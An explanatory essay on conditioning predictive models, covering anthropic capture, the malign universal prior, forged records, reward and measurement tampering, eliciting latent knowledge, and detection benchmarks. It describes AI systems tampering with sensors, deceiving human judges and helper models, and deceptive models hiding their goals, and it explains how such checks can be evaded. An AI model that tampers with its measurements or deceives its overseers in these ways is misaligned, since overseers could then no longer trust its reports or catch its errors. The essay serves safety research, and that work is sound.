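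If a user supplies a flood report, it is probably fiction under the first account, but under the second it is a genuine page that got past the filter, and the predictor should continue it with details of the real flood. Small traces of the flood favour the second account, such as a 2011 budget that might include repairs to a bridge no page describes as damaged. To remove all such traces, the developers would have to know everything the flood affected.

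A different error occurs when the camera is too wide, so that the model predicts any text stream that resembles its training data. It may then treat a prompt as a prompt and continue it with whatever the user would write next in a longer one. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can hide the fact that a text is a prompt from a capable model. Some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to produce, so a fake observation may contain mistakes that the model can detect. They would prefer a model that recognises the prompt and still forecasts what would follow if the text appeared in its training data. Even a model with the right camera might predict that the text comes from a collection of prompts, if the training data contains such collections. They expect developers to work on this problem anyway, since a model that only extends prompts is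 of little use.

### A fixed physical camera and a general inductor

These choices all concern real collections of text. Hubinger and colleagues also compare two broader ways in which a model could represent its source of data. A general inductor considers every computable account of where its data come from. In its ideal form, it works as follows:

1. It lists every computable procedure that could have produced the records and gives each a starting weight by the length of its description, as in the comparison of the event and camera models.
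2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the procedure gave to the records so far.
3. It works out what each procedure implies about the next record.
4. It averages these forecasts according to the weights.

If $D$ is the file so far, $o$ the next record and $L(h)$ the length in bits of procedure $h$, the forecast is

$$P(o\mid D)=\frac{\sum_h 2^{-L(h)}\,P_h(D)\,P_h(o\mid D)}{\sum_h 2^{-L(h)}\,P_h(D)}$$

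A predictor with a fixed physical camera can use the same formula, but its sum includes only actual physical recording processes, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". The predictor may be uncertain about details, such as how strict a filter was, but any procedure outside the permitted set has a weight of zero, and no record can change that.

In the river example, the physical account is that a gauge in the valley sends the readings to the file. The general inductor also includes an account in which a computer simulates the valley and sends simulated readings instead. If the simulation is accurate, both accounts give every past reading the same probability, so those readings are no evidence against the simulation. The forecasts differ only because the simulation's operators could change later readings. They might run the simulation correctly for years and then alter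 one reading that somebody will use to make a decision.

Hubinger and colleagues call this problem anthropic capture, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's own situation as an observer. They worry that a hostile future AI system might run many simulations of the predictor to influence its forecasts. If the predictor gives such simulations a high probability from the start, whoever runs them can influence its forecasts for any prompt.

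An unlikely prompt can also raise the probability that a predictor assigns to a simulated source. Suppose a user conditions the predictor on 40 fair coins all coming up heads, which has a chance of $2^{-40}$, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. If the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to a simulated source, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulation's operators would arrange this result, the combined probability is 1 in a billion. The simulation is then about 1,100 times as likely as luck. A predictor whose model of the recording process is fixed as a physical camera assigns the simulation zero probability. It can still assign some probability to a trick coin or a false report, since both are physical explanations.

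Better prompts cannot remove this risk, because anything a user puts in a prompt could also happen in a simulation. Users can keep their conditions close to what is likely, but that limits what they can ask. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the solution is to get a predictor with a fixed physical camera, and that being confident it has one will probably require tools for inspecting the network's internal computation.

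### The universal prior

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who described the vault, made an earlier form of this argument about the universal prior. This prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is the starting weights that the ideal general inductor gives to all programs. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the main steps. Very short programs can produce complicated worlds, as in Conway's Game of Life, where a few rules for switching squares on and off produce elaborate patterns. Some simulated worlds may contain agents with preferences. If these agents want to affect our world, they have a reason to alter their own program's output so that a predictor here gives the forecasts they want.

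To keep their influence, the agents have to match the data, because one badly wrong prediction would greatly reduce their program's weight. Their program also needs to be short. A program that simply models the river readings has to specify the laws of our world and then pick out one gauge on one river. Defenders of the argument think the agents' program can be shorter, because the agents can work out which data are worth predicting, so the program need not specify them.

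In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano retells the argument as a story in which our own civilisation lasts for an extremely long time, spreads through the universe and comes to believe that it exists inside somebody's reasoning about the universal prior. He says the story isn't particularly realistic and that he wrote it to clear up common confusions.

Some critics note that no program can compute the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* points out that agents inside a program therefore cannot use the prior or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for worlds where somebody uses it. This objection weakens the argument about the ideal prior. It applies less to Hubinger and colleagues, because any real predictor would use a computable approximation, which agents elsewhere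 could in principle study. But the argument then has to show that the approximation still includes such agents, and no general result establishes this.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a different objection, which its author has since partly given up. If the universal prior is a sound way to reason and gives substantial weight to a simulation whose operators interfere, then people should take that possibility seriously too, and the forecasts are not the result of an attack. Even so, the operators can still make the forecasts useless to somebody who wants to know about the river. Other critics question the agents' motives, since many groups with opposing aims would compete for the same small influence and might prefer to spend their resources in their own world.

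### Comparing the complexity of cameras

Whether training would produce a general inductor depends partly on which camera is simplest to describe. Hubinger and colleagues measure simplicity by how much a model needs beyond a good model of the world. The rule "predict the next record" adds very little, but the model also needs a rule for which records count. That second rule has to cover cases absent from training, such as several possible streams of data or a world with no people left to collect any.

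Some researchers think the general inductor, which infers the source of the data from all possible sources, probably has the shortest rule. A rule that assumes a fixed physical camera must also exclude simulated sources, which makes it longer. If the exclusion took 20 bits and training strictly favored shorter descriptions, the odds against the fixed camera would be about a million to one.

Their other worry is a deceptive model, which has its own goal and predicts well in training only because this helps it pursue that goal later. Such a model needs no built-in rule for extending the camera, because it can work out case by case which forecasts would gain it the most power. Forbidding simulated sources could therefore make an honest predictor more complex than a deceptive one. However, a deceptive model also needs a camera, in the broad sense of a rule that determines how well its goal is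 being met. If its goal is to produce paperclips, the rule has to count paperclips in any possible world. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of deception depends mainly on which of these rules is more complex. They consider prediction one of the easier goals to instil, since a goal such as satisfying human preferences takes much longer to specify.

One proposed remedy is for developers to collect data as simply as possible, so that the correct description of the recording process is short. A dataset that contains all pages from a list of websites between two dates is easier to describe than one that has passed through a dozen filters, some of which are trained networks. But the filters make the data more useful. Selectively deleting unwanted facts would also complicate the recording process, so this remedy conflicts with the proposal to make conditions plausible by filtering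 the data.

The alternative is to train a separate camera model. The main predictor would output information about the world, and the camera model would turn this into what the camera would record. The main predictor's target might then be much simpler. If developers also trained the camera model with a strong preference for fast computation, it could not easily become a general inductor, which has to compare many hypotheses. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the camera model might still learn the wrong thing. It would also be difficult to train, because developers have no data that pairs what actually happened with what the camera recorded.

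The comparison counts only the length of the description, but a trained network also has limited computation for each forecast. A general search over possible sources is short to describe but takes a lot of computation to run. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hope that a model will not use capacity on simulations, since simulations do not improve its training loss. They reply that a general-purpose search would include simulations as a side effect, but this is true only if the network performs such a search.

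Jacob Pfau, the commenter who raised the cleaning of training data, also questioned whether the views of Hubinger and colleagues are consistent. They expect situational awareness to be of little use for predicting text, yet they treat a model's reasoning about its own situation as a serious danger. Hubinger replied that situational awareness does help a little, but this does not explain why a model that gains so little from it would come to reason about simulations. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain which kind of predictor training produces, and they expect that only inspecting trained networks, not theory, can settle the question.

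## Why tampering with the record can be the likeliest prediction

A predictor with a fixed physical camera ignores simulated sources, but people can also fake records in the physical world. An accurate predictor has to assign fakes the right probability, and for some prompts a fake is the most likely explanation.

### Conditions on records

Suppose a user wants the recipe for a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. Nobody has one, so the user gives a language model a newspaper story announcing the discovery and asks it to continue with the published method. The user wants to condition on somebody having found the material, but a prompt is an observation conditional, so it can only require that the story exists. Hubinger and colleagues point out that users can influence the state of the predicted world only through observations that imply that state.

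If $o$ is the story and $s$ a possible state of the world, the predictor weighs each state by

$$P(s\mid o)=\frac{p(s)\,p(o\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}p(s')\,p(o\mid s')}$$

A state gets a high weight if it was likely beforehand and would often produce the story. The formula has no term for whether the story is true in that state.

Statisticians know this distinction from incomplete data. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) separates the event that somebody makes an observation from the event that the observation describes, and warns that confusing them can lead to flawed probabilities. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, which is empty. The fact that the car isn't behind door 3 would, on its own, leave doors 1 and 2 equally likely. But the host always opens door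 3 if the car is behind door 2, and does so only half the time if it is behind door 1. Given that he opened door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is therefore two thirds, even though what he showed the contestant was true.

### A breakthrough, a hoax and a forger

With invented numbers, we can compare three explanations for reports of the new material:

- A genuine breakthrough has a prior probability of 1 in a million and produces each report with probability 0.5.
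- An isolated hoax has a prior of 1 in 100,000. It produces the first report with probability 0.2 and each further one with probability 0.001, because other laboratories and newspapers rarely repeat the false claim.
- A coordinated forger has a prior of 1 in 10 million and produces all the reports together with probability 0.5, however many there are.

After one report, the weights are 0.5 in a million for the breakthrough, 2 in a million for the hoax and 0.05 in a million for the forger. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 20%, 78% and 2%. A second report halves the breakthrough's weight, divides the hoax's by 1,000 and leaves the forger's unchanged.

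| Reports | Breakthrough | Isolated hoax | Forger | Breakthrough, if genuine reports come in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.7% | 17% | 90% |
| 3 | 71% | under 0.1% | 29% | 90% |
| 5 | 38% | under 0.1% | 62% | 89% |
| 10 | 2% | under 0.1% | 98% | 86% |

The second report helps for the same reason that a second witness helps in court. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), on legal proof, considers two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Lying witnesses would be unlikely to invent the same story separately, so each testimony strengthens the other. But after the second report, a hoax is already too unlikely to matter, and every further report makes forgery more likely.

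In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same reversal without a forger. They imagine a Roman pot from either Britain or Italy, and a test for a trace element that gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, the maker added the element on purpose, and the test is then positive 90% of the time wherever the pot came from. Confidence that the pot is British rises over the first five positive tests, then falls back towards 50%, because an unbroken run of positives suggests that the maker added the element. The paper applies the same calculation to police line-ups, using measured error rates for witnesses. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

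In both their examples, the hidden fault is equally common whichever answer is true, so confidence falls only to its starting level of 50%. The forger, however, exists only where nobody has made the discovery, so confidence in the breakthrough falls towards zero.

### When genuine reports depend on one another

The 98% figure assumes that genuine reports are independent and that each laboratory has a 0.5 probability of publishing one. Ten reports together therefore have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 even when the discovery is real.

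Once a famous discovery is published, other laboratories test it and newspapers cover it, so reports of a real discovery tend to appear together or not at all. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes the same pattern in sensors that check for a diamond. Without tampering, typically either all or none of the measurements show the diamond, and a tamperer has to reproduce that agreement.

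The last column of the table assumes that the first genuine report still has a probability of 0.5 but that each later one follows with probability 0.95. The breakthrough then has an 86% share after ten reports, and the forger becomes more likely only at the 46th. If genuine reports always came together, the breakthrough would stay ten times as likely as the forger, as it was at the start, however many reports arrived.

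Dependence between reports can also make the hoax more probable. If later reports copy the first, a hoax might produce each of them with probability 0.5 instead of 0.001. If the assumptions for the other two explanations stay the same, the hoax would still have a probability of 77% after two reports. The most useful records are therefore those that a real discovery reliably causes and a false announcement doesn't, such as measurements by laboratories that made the material themselves.

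### What the predictor's forecast looks like

An event model assigns zero probability to a report of a breakthrough unless the breakthrough happened. After the first report, it therefore assigns probability 1 to the breakthrough, and the next nine reports don't change that. It forecasts successful replications, new power cables and a recipe that works. If the ten independent reports in the example really had appeared, this forecast would be wrong 98% of the time.

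A camera model assigns 98% probability to the forger, but a user who reads only the model's text may not notice. A competent forgery will most likely continue competently, so the recipe sampled from the camera model may look as convincing as the event model's. Signs of the forger would appear in the camera model's other forecasts, such as the probability that an independent laboratory fails to make the material, unless the forger controls that laboratory's report too.

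The camera model is accurate and has no preferences, including about whether the user is deceived or whether the material exists. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested. They distinguish predicting what agents will do, including when they will deceive, from being an agent that chooses its predictions to bring about an outcome. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post, similarly describes generative models as having no preferences and returning worlds that satisfy a condition, weighted by how likely those worlds are. Any preference in the example belongs to the forger, who is part of the predicted world.

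Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with forgers that are AI systems. Their example is a prompt containing an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, such a game was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a prompt that presents a research result far beyond what people seem able to produce makes an AI author more likely, and that author might want to manipulate whoever reads the result. They think this could be dangerous even if the predictor were much less capable than the system it was imitating, just as it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

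The probability a predictor assigns to such an author depends on its prior, which nobody knows. The danger also assumes that the author expects people to run predictors and prepares the world for their prompts. Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that, given a surprisingly good result, the predictor might make the milder inference that the whole field was further ahead. The breakthrough in the example would then have a prior much higher than 1 in a million, which would limit how strange the explanations could become.

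### Sampling a record and choosing a plan

In the example, the user samples from a conditional distribution, so tampering appears in proportion to its probability. Other users will want the predictor to help them choose an action, and using it this way can make tampering that was rare the usual result.

Suppose a town wants a "normal" reading in the next storm from the same river gauge, which jams on 5% of storm days. The town can do nothing, build a relief channel, or clamp the gauge's arm. If it does nothing, the river almost always rises. A relief channel keeps the river at its normal level in 90% of storms.

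| Plan | River stays normal | Gauge reads "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Open the relief channel | 90% | 90.5% |
| Clamp the gauge | 0.1% | 100% |

Every forecast in the last column is correct. A program that carries out the plan with the best forecast reading clamps the gauge every time, and the town floods. The SmartVault's search procedure fails in the same way.

Suppose a user only asks the predictor what probably happened, given that the gauge read "normal" during the storm. From what it has learned about towns, the predictor assigns 90% to doing nothing, 9.9% to opening the channel and 0.1% to clamping the gauge. Multiplying these by the last column and rescaling gives 34% for doing nothing, 66% for the channel and 0.7% for the clamp. The river flooded in about a third of these cases, and the gauge still read "normal" nearly always because debris had jammed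 it by accident.

A search of limited size falls between these two uses. Suppose a program picks plans at random from those that towns actually carry out and keeps the one with the best forecast reading. With 100 draws, the chance that at least one plan clamps the gauge is about 10%. With 1,000 draws it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The predictor is the same in all three cases.

Hubinger and colleagues agree that planning directly with a predictor would probably require some access to what it has inferred about the world, but they treat planning as one of many possible uses.

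### When the planner exploits the predictor's mistakes

Experiments show that a longer search can make plans worse, though for a different reason. Tian, Wen and Li (*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, 2026) studied planners that use learned world models to steer simulated agents towards a goal image. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. In each of 30 rounds, the planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted results were closest to the goal, and sampled the next round from around them. When carried out, the plans from round 11 succeeded on 56% of the problems, but those from round 30 succeeded on only 39%, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling.

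In these experiments, the search found action sequences whose results the model mispredicted, and nothing interfered with the camera. With the gauge, the model predicts the reading correctly and the plan is still bad. A more accurate model would help the planners that Tian and colleagues tested, but it would make the program that clamps the gauge more reliable. Both failures can come from faulty records, however. In the two-room task, the bad plans exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images.

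Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish exploiting a world model's errors from tampering with inputs. They expect the first to be the milder problem, since it usually makes the system ineffective. A system that tampers with its inputs often remains competent while it pursues the wrong result.

### Tampering with an agent's inputs

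Everitt and Hutter study tampering in a grid of tiles where an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The agent earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock there. The program that awards the points receives only a view of the nine tiles at and around the agent. One special tile adds a picture of a diamond to this view, like a photograph taped in front of a camera, and the picture moves with the agent. The agent scores best by collecting fake diamonds until they fill the view and then walking to the goal area. The pictures also block the agent's sight, so it helps to memorise the route first.

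They draw such situations as causal influence diagrams, as Friedl and colleagues do for the weather reporter. A system has a tampering incentive towards a variable if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its score, without passing through any of its later decisions. In the grid, the chain runs from the action to the way the view works, to the view, and to the reward. For the town's program, it runs from the plan to the condition of the gauge, to the reading, and to the score.

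The chain exists only because somebody has attached a choice and a score to the forecasts. A predictor that learns from a fixed file and reports probabilities has neither, so it has no incentive in the diagram to clamp anything. Everitt and Hutter caution that incentives describe what very capable systems would tend to do, and that a real system's behaviour also depends on its training. But one of their examples did happen, when a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself so that it only appeared to human judges to be holding it.

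Their remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the score from the system's estimate of the state instead of from its observations. In the town's case, the program would compare the forecasts for the river, 0.1%, 90% and 0.1%, and open the channel. The gauge would still provide information, but clamping it would no longer raise the score. Everitt and Hutter note that people may be unable to interpret the estimate, that its format may change as the system learns, and that it may not clearly separate the world from the way the system observes it. A score attached to the wrong part of the estimate would reward the system for believing there are pictures of diamonds rather than actual diamonds.

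Ward, Everitt and colleagues use the same diagrams for systems that learn from human approval. They consider giving the human judge a helper that points out mistakes or attempts at manipulation. This may make the judge harder to fool, but the system's behaviour still affects the score through the judge, and the system now has an incentive to deceive the helper too.

They also describe path-specific objectives, which leave chosen causal chains out of the calculation. With such an objective, the program would score every plan as if the gauge were in the condition it would have been in if the town had done nothing. The clamp would then score 5.1%, the same as doing nothing, and the channel would still score 90.5%. The method needs a model in which the gauge's condition is a separate variable that people can identify, so the boundary problem arises again.

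### Likelier conditions

A user who only samples can try to choose prompts that keep tampering improbable. The simplest way is to ask for likelier things. If a condition has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a world without a forger, and a forger can always arrange it, seeing it multiplies the odds of a forger by 1,000. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, another forum post, derives this rule and recommends the broadest condition that is still sufficient. Naming the laboratory, the month and the journal in a prompt makes the condition less likely in a world without a forger, but a forger can still arrange it.

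Users can also ask for a less ambitious result. Suppose a material that works only at −20°C has a prior of 1 in 10,000, and the other numbers stay the same. After two reports, the probability of a real breakthrough is then 99.8%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying less and less likely conditions in turn, measuring the quality of the output, and stopping when it no longer improves, since going further adds risk without benefit. This doesn't help someone who needs a room-temperature material.

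The prior probability that a forger already exists limits how far a prompt can lower the chance that the record was forged. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that make new AI systems unlikely in the predicted world, such as news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. These prompts lower the chance that somebody builds a hostile system later, but they can't lower the chance that one already exists and wrote the news. Training only on older data, from a time when such a system was less likely to exist, would reduce that chance but leave out useful data.

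Another way to keep each condition likely is to split a problem into parts and sample an answer to each separately. Feeding one answer into the next prompt would defeat the purpose, because a year's research that appears overnight is even less likely than the same research after a year. Taking many samples can also add risk. If each sample has an independent 2% chance of coming from a forger, 50 samples have a 64% chance of including at least one that does. If the predictor in effect already fixes whether a forger exists, and only the users are uncertain, the samples are all safe or all unsafe and taking more adds no risk.

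*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* also asks whether conditioning is worth the risk at all. Let $n$ be the probability that a world sampled without any condition contains no manipulator, and $c$ the chance that a plan would succeed if people simply carried it out. Conditioning on the plan's success then gives a genuine success with probability

$$\frac{nc}{nc+1-n}$$

For $n=0.99$ and $c=0.1$ this is 91%, much better than the 10% chance of carrying out the plan. For $n=0.6$ and $c=0.4$ it is 37.5%, slightly worse than the 40% chance of just trying. The formula assumes that the real world contains no manipulator, that a manipulator can meet any condition and that one genuine written success is all the user needs. It therefore supports conditioning for tasks whose result fits in a document, such as a recipe, but is of little use for a political agreement or a trained team of researchers,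 which a user can't copy out of a text.

### More records and signed testimony

So that a predictor treats a text as real research and not as a joke or parody, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations, such as that the text is still online several days later, that experts have analysed it in detail, and that researchers have signed statements that it is correct. They think this should largely solve the problem of fiction.

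The value of more records against a forger depends on how hard each one is to fake. In the example, the forger produces ten reports as easily as one. Suppose instead that the user chooses records that the forger would have to fake separately, each with a success rate of 0.4, while genuine reports still appear with probability 0.5. After ten of these records, the probability of the breakthrough is 99%. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar recovery for the Roman pots, where confidence falls for a while and then rises towards certainty if the test keeps some accuracy even on pots with the added element.

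Digital signatures are meant to make faking hard. Each is a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate for a given text, but that anyone can check. Suppose a respected physicist signs a statement in 80% of the cases with two genuine reports, hoaxers never obtain a signature, and the forger obtains one in 2% of cases. With a signature, the forger's share after two reports drops from 17% to 0.5%. But a signature shows only that somebody used the key. If the forger can always steal the key or deceive the physicist, the share rises to 20%, because a signature then accompanies every forgery but only 80% of the genuine cases.

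A user who invents the physicist's statement for a prompt doesn't have the key, so the signature will be invalid, and a capable predictor might notice. Hubinger and colleagues suggest leaving out anything a user can't imitate and letting the predictor fill in whatever is most plausible. They add that the omission may also be a clue, since the missing items are exactly the ones that are hard to fake. For prompts that might contradict themselves, they propose conditioning on a checking program's result instead of the item it checks. Here the prompt would state that a program had accepted the signature. This avoids including an invalid signature, but a forger could fake the program's report too.

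### Random audits

Suppose a national laboratory remakes one in every hundred newly announced materials, chosen at random. A forger can't know which ones it will pick, so the audits deter forgery. Conditioning a predictor on a successful audit can still backfire, because the likeliest prediction may be that someone tampered with the record.

Suppose that real materials always pass, that one forger in ten can rig the draw and write the audit report, and that the other forgers get past a real audit 5% of the time. If a prompt adds to the two reports that the draw picked this material and the audit confirmed it, the breakthrough's weight falls by a factor of 100, because the draw had only a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. The forgers who can rig the draw lose no weight, so the forger's share rises from 17% to 67%. If the laboratory instead audits every announcement, the same confirmation leaves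 the breakthrough's weight unchanged, and the forger's share falls to about 3%. Users should therefore prefer checks that would have happened anyway to checks that depended on chance.

Hubinger and colleagues propose random numbers for a different problem and meet the same difficulty. People act on forecasts, so a forecast can make itself true. If a trusted predictor forecasts that a share price will fall, investors sell and the price falls. A forecast of a rise might have come true in the same way, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast the predictor should give. Its training file contains no case in which its own output changed the record, so the file doesn't settle whether the predictor should take that influence into account. A predictor that took it into account might favour forecasts that make the world easier to predict, even if accuracy were its only goal.

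They propose that people commit in advance to ignoring the predictor's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and that users then condition on that result. Nobody reads the forecast in the predicted world, so it can't influence anything directly. If people really make such commitments, conditioning on one does little to make tampering more likely. The random result does more, because a predictor can also explain it by a forger who interfered with the generator or misled people about whether it was random. Other predictors in the same world might still anticipate the unread forecast and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this method and see somewhat more hope in conditioning on worlds that contain no powerful AI systems, although the floor applies to that condition too.

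## Learning about the events from a predictor of records

Careful prompts can make tampering less likely, but the answer is still a forecast of a record, so finding out whether the river rose requires another method. One option is to compare the forecast with other sensors, and another is to read the answer from inside the predictor. A more radical option is to rewrite the training data so that statements about the river have a different form from statements about the gauge.

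### Sensors outside the score

A town that searches for the plan with the best forecast gauge reading ends up clamping the gauge. Suppose the town also has a pressure sensor on the river bed. The predictor learns from both instruments' records, but the search ranks plans by the gauge alone. For the clamp, the predictor forecasts "normal" at the gauge and a 0.999 probability of "high" at the river bed. For the relief channel, it forecasts "normal" at both in most storms. People can compare the two forecasts and reject the clamp before anyone installs it.

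*Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a forum post on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), describes a search for plans that is scored on the predicted readings of some sensors but not others. The score can favor plans that tamper with the scored sensors, but it gives no advantage to plans that also fool the other sensors or hide the tampering from people. A mismatch between the forecasts for the scored and unscored sensors is therefore evidence that the plan involves tampering.

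A stricter version also keeps the river-bed sensor's readings out of the predictor's training data. The predictor then can't forecast them, so people can check the plan only after carrying it out, which for a river means after the flood. The predictor might still infer that the sensor exists from other records, such as an invoice for installing it.

Both versions catch careless tampering, which changes only the readings used in the score. A reader of *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* objected that the easiest plan may be one that fools every sensor at once, such as replacing the diamond with a counterfeit. In the river example, a wall of sandbags around the monitoring site would keep the water low at both instruments while the rest of the town floods. The reader thought the method would work best if the search ignored a whole kind of data that takes separate work to fake. Insurance claims would be a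 better check than the river-bed sensor, because sandbags around the instruments wouldn't prevent flood damage elsewhere in town.

The check also gets weaker if people repeat the search until a plan passes. Suppose that, of every 1,000 plans with a top score at the gauge, 989 tamper with the gauge only, 10 produce false readings on both instruments and 1 really keeps the river low. The check rejects the first plan 98.9% of the time, which is a useful warning. But if people keep searching, the plan that finally passes produces false readings on both instruments in 10 cases out of 11. Rejecting every mismatch in effect adds the river-bed sensor to the score.

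The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* says that several proposals, including some that use extra sensors, depend on two hopes. The first is that people can always expose the tampering by deploying another sensor or running another experiment, perhaps with help from an AI system. The counterfeit diamond and the sandbags are a problem for this hope. The second is that covert tampering resembles visible tampering, for example because both exploit the same unfamiliar physics, so examples of visible tampering help people detect the covert kind. The post offers one or two counterexamples to each proposal.

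### Training a reporter

A predictor that forecasts the river-bed sensor and the flood stories correctly after someone clamps the gauge probably has some internal representation of the river's height. Christiano and colleagues considered training a second model, called a reporter, to extract such information. The reporter receives the predictor's internal activity and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the river high?", and returns an answer. People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer, then ask it about cases they can't judge.

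A reporter that does well in training might be a translator, which finds the predictor's representation of the river and puts it into words. It might instead be a simulator of the human judge, which works out what the judge would conclude from the gauge reading and gives that answer. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post, describes this as the difference between telling the truth about what happened and inferring how a particular observer perceives it. The two agree on every training case that the judge got right. In an icy storm with a jammed gauge, the translator answers "yes" and the simulator answers "no". The simulator is an example of the evaluation simulator in Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

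Whether training produces the translator or the simulator depends on which is easier to learn, and the translator may be harder. A predictor might represent pressures and flows at many points, with no single variable for the river's height. Similarly, the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted them accurately without using Newton's quantities. The simulator needs a model of a person reading a gauge, and a predictor trained on text has to model people anyway. As predictors improve, their internal description of the world may become more complicated while the judge stays the same, which would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered rewarding reporters for being simple or fast, but for each idea they described a case in which training would still produce the simulator.

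In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited others to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The organisers were surprised by the quality of the entries, but they had already considered most of the approaches. They grouped the main families of proposals by the counterexamples to them.

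### Whether the usual reason still applies

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a test that doesn't need a judge to label answers. It has two steps:

1. On cases without tampering, find the reason why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond.
2. For a new plan, check whether the same reason still produces the forecast.

Normally, the footage shows a diamond because there is a diamond on the pedestal. If a thief covers the lens with a picture of the diamond, the predicted footage is the same, but the predictor has to derive it from the thief's actions and the picture. A test that detects this difference would flag the plan without having to identify what had gone wrong.

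The method would also flag harmless changes. If the town replaces the float gauge with a radar instrument, the readings appear for a new reason even though nobody has tampered with them. It also requires a way to find and write down the "reason" for a network's output, and the post acknowledges that its outline hides a lot of complexity.

A deeper difficulty is that the predictor's computation may not distinguish the two cases at all. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains this with prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by choosing a smaller number $a$ at random and testing whether

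$$a^{n-1} \equiv 1 \pmod n$$

which means that $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every $a$ that shares no factor with it. It passes because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Numbers that pass in this way without being prime are called Carmichael numbers.

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons, but a program that runs it does the same multiplications for both, so someone inspecting the program would find no step that distinguishes them. In the analogy, a forecast of reassuring footage corresponds to passing the test, a diamond in the vault to a prime, and tampering to a Carmichael number. Christiano and colleagues had argued that a predictor must represent the thief's tampering whenever its forecast relies on that tampering.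 The analogy describes a predictor that forecasts the footage correctly without ever distinguishing tampering from the normal case, so a reporter would have nothing to translate.

The post discusses a weak point in the analogy, which is that mathematicians have better tests that can detect Carmichael numbers. The argument therefore holds only if training finds the equivalent of the Fermat test and people have no method that can learn a stronger one. Whether this is true of real predictors is an open question.

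### A benchmark for tampering, 2023

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the hope that covert tampering resembles visible tampering. Their paper, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, describes four datasets in which each example contains a text about a situation, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the detection methods don't receive. In a small trusted part of the data, the measurements always match the truth. The rest is untrusted and includes "fake positives", in which every measurement is positive although the event did not occur.

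| Dataset | Event | Measurements | Training examples | Trusted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Diamond object is still in a Python list | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | 25,000 | 20%, from simple code templates |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | 3,825 | 11%, in simple language |
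| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | 5,313 | 25%, with fewer kinds of condition |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | 10%, functions of at most four lines |

In one fake positive from the vault dataset, the protector's code overwrites the functions that report the shine and the contents. The robber's code then removes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness, so all three measurements are positive. In the text dataset, meeting the last condition triggers three changes to a text, and other conditions can trigger similar changes. For the stories dataset, GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted the auditor's findings and supplied the "true" answer about the money, so the event is itself a record that a language model produced.

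Several measurements help because tampering may fool only some of them. Suppose a thief has an independent 0.8 probability of fooling each of three sensors. The thief fools all three in 51% of attempts, and the sensors disagree in 48%. People can find the disagreements without knowing what really happened. A detector can then learn what the predictor's internal activity looks like in those cases and search for the same pattern where all three sensors agree. If the thief uses one trick that fools all three or none, there are no disagreements to learn from.

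The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements and then compared several ways of separating real positives from fake ones:

- **Evidence of tampering:** train a linear probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree.
- **Dirtiness:** train a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake ones differ more from the trusted kind.
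- **Concept erasure:** remove from the network's internal activity the direction that shows whether all measurements are positive, then train a probe on the trusted examples.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning:** retrain the whole network, but don't train its combined forecast on untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive.

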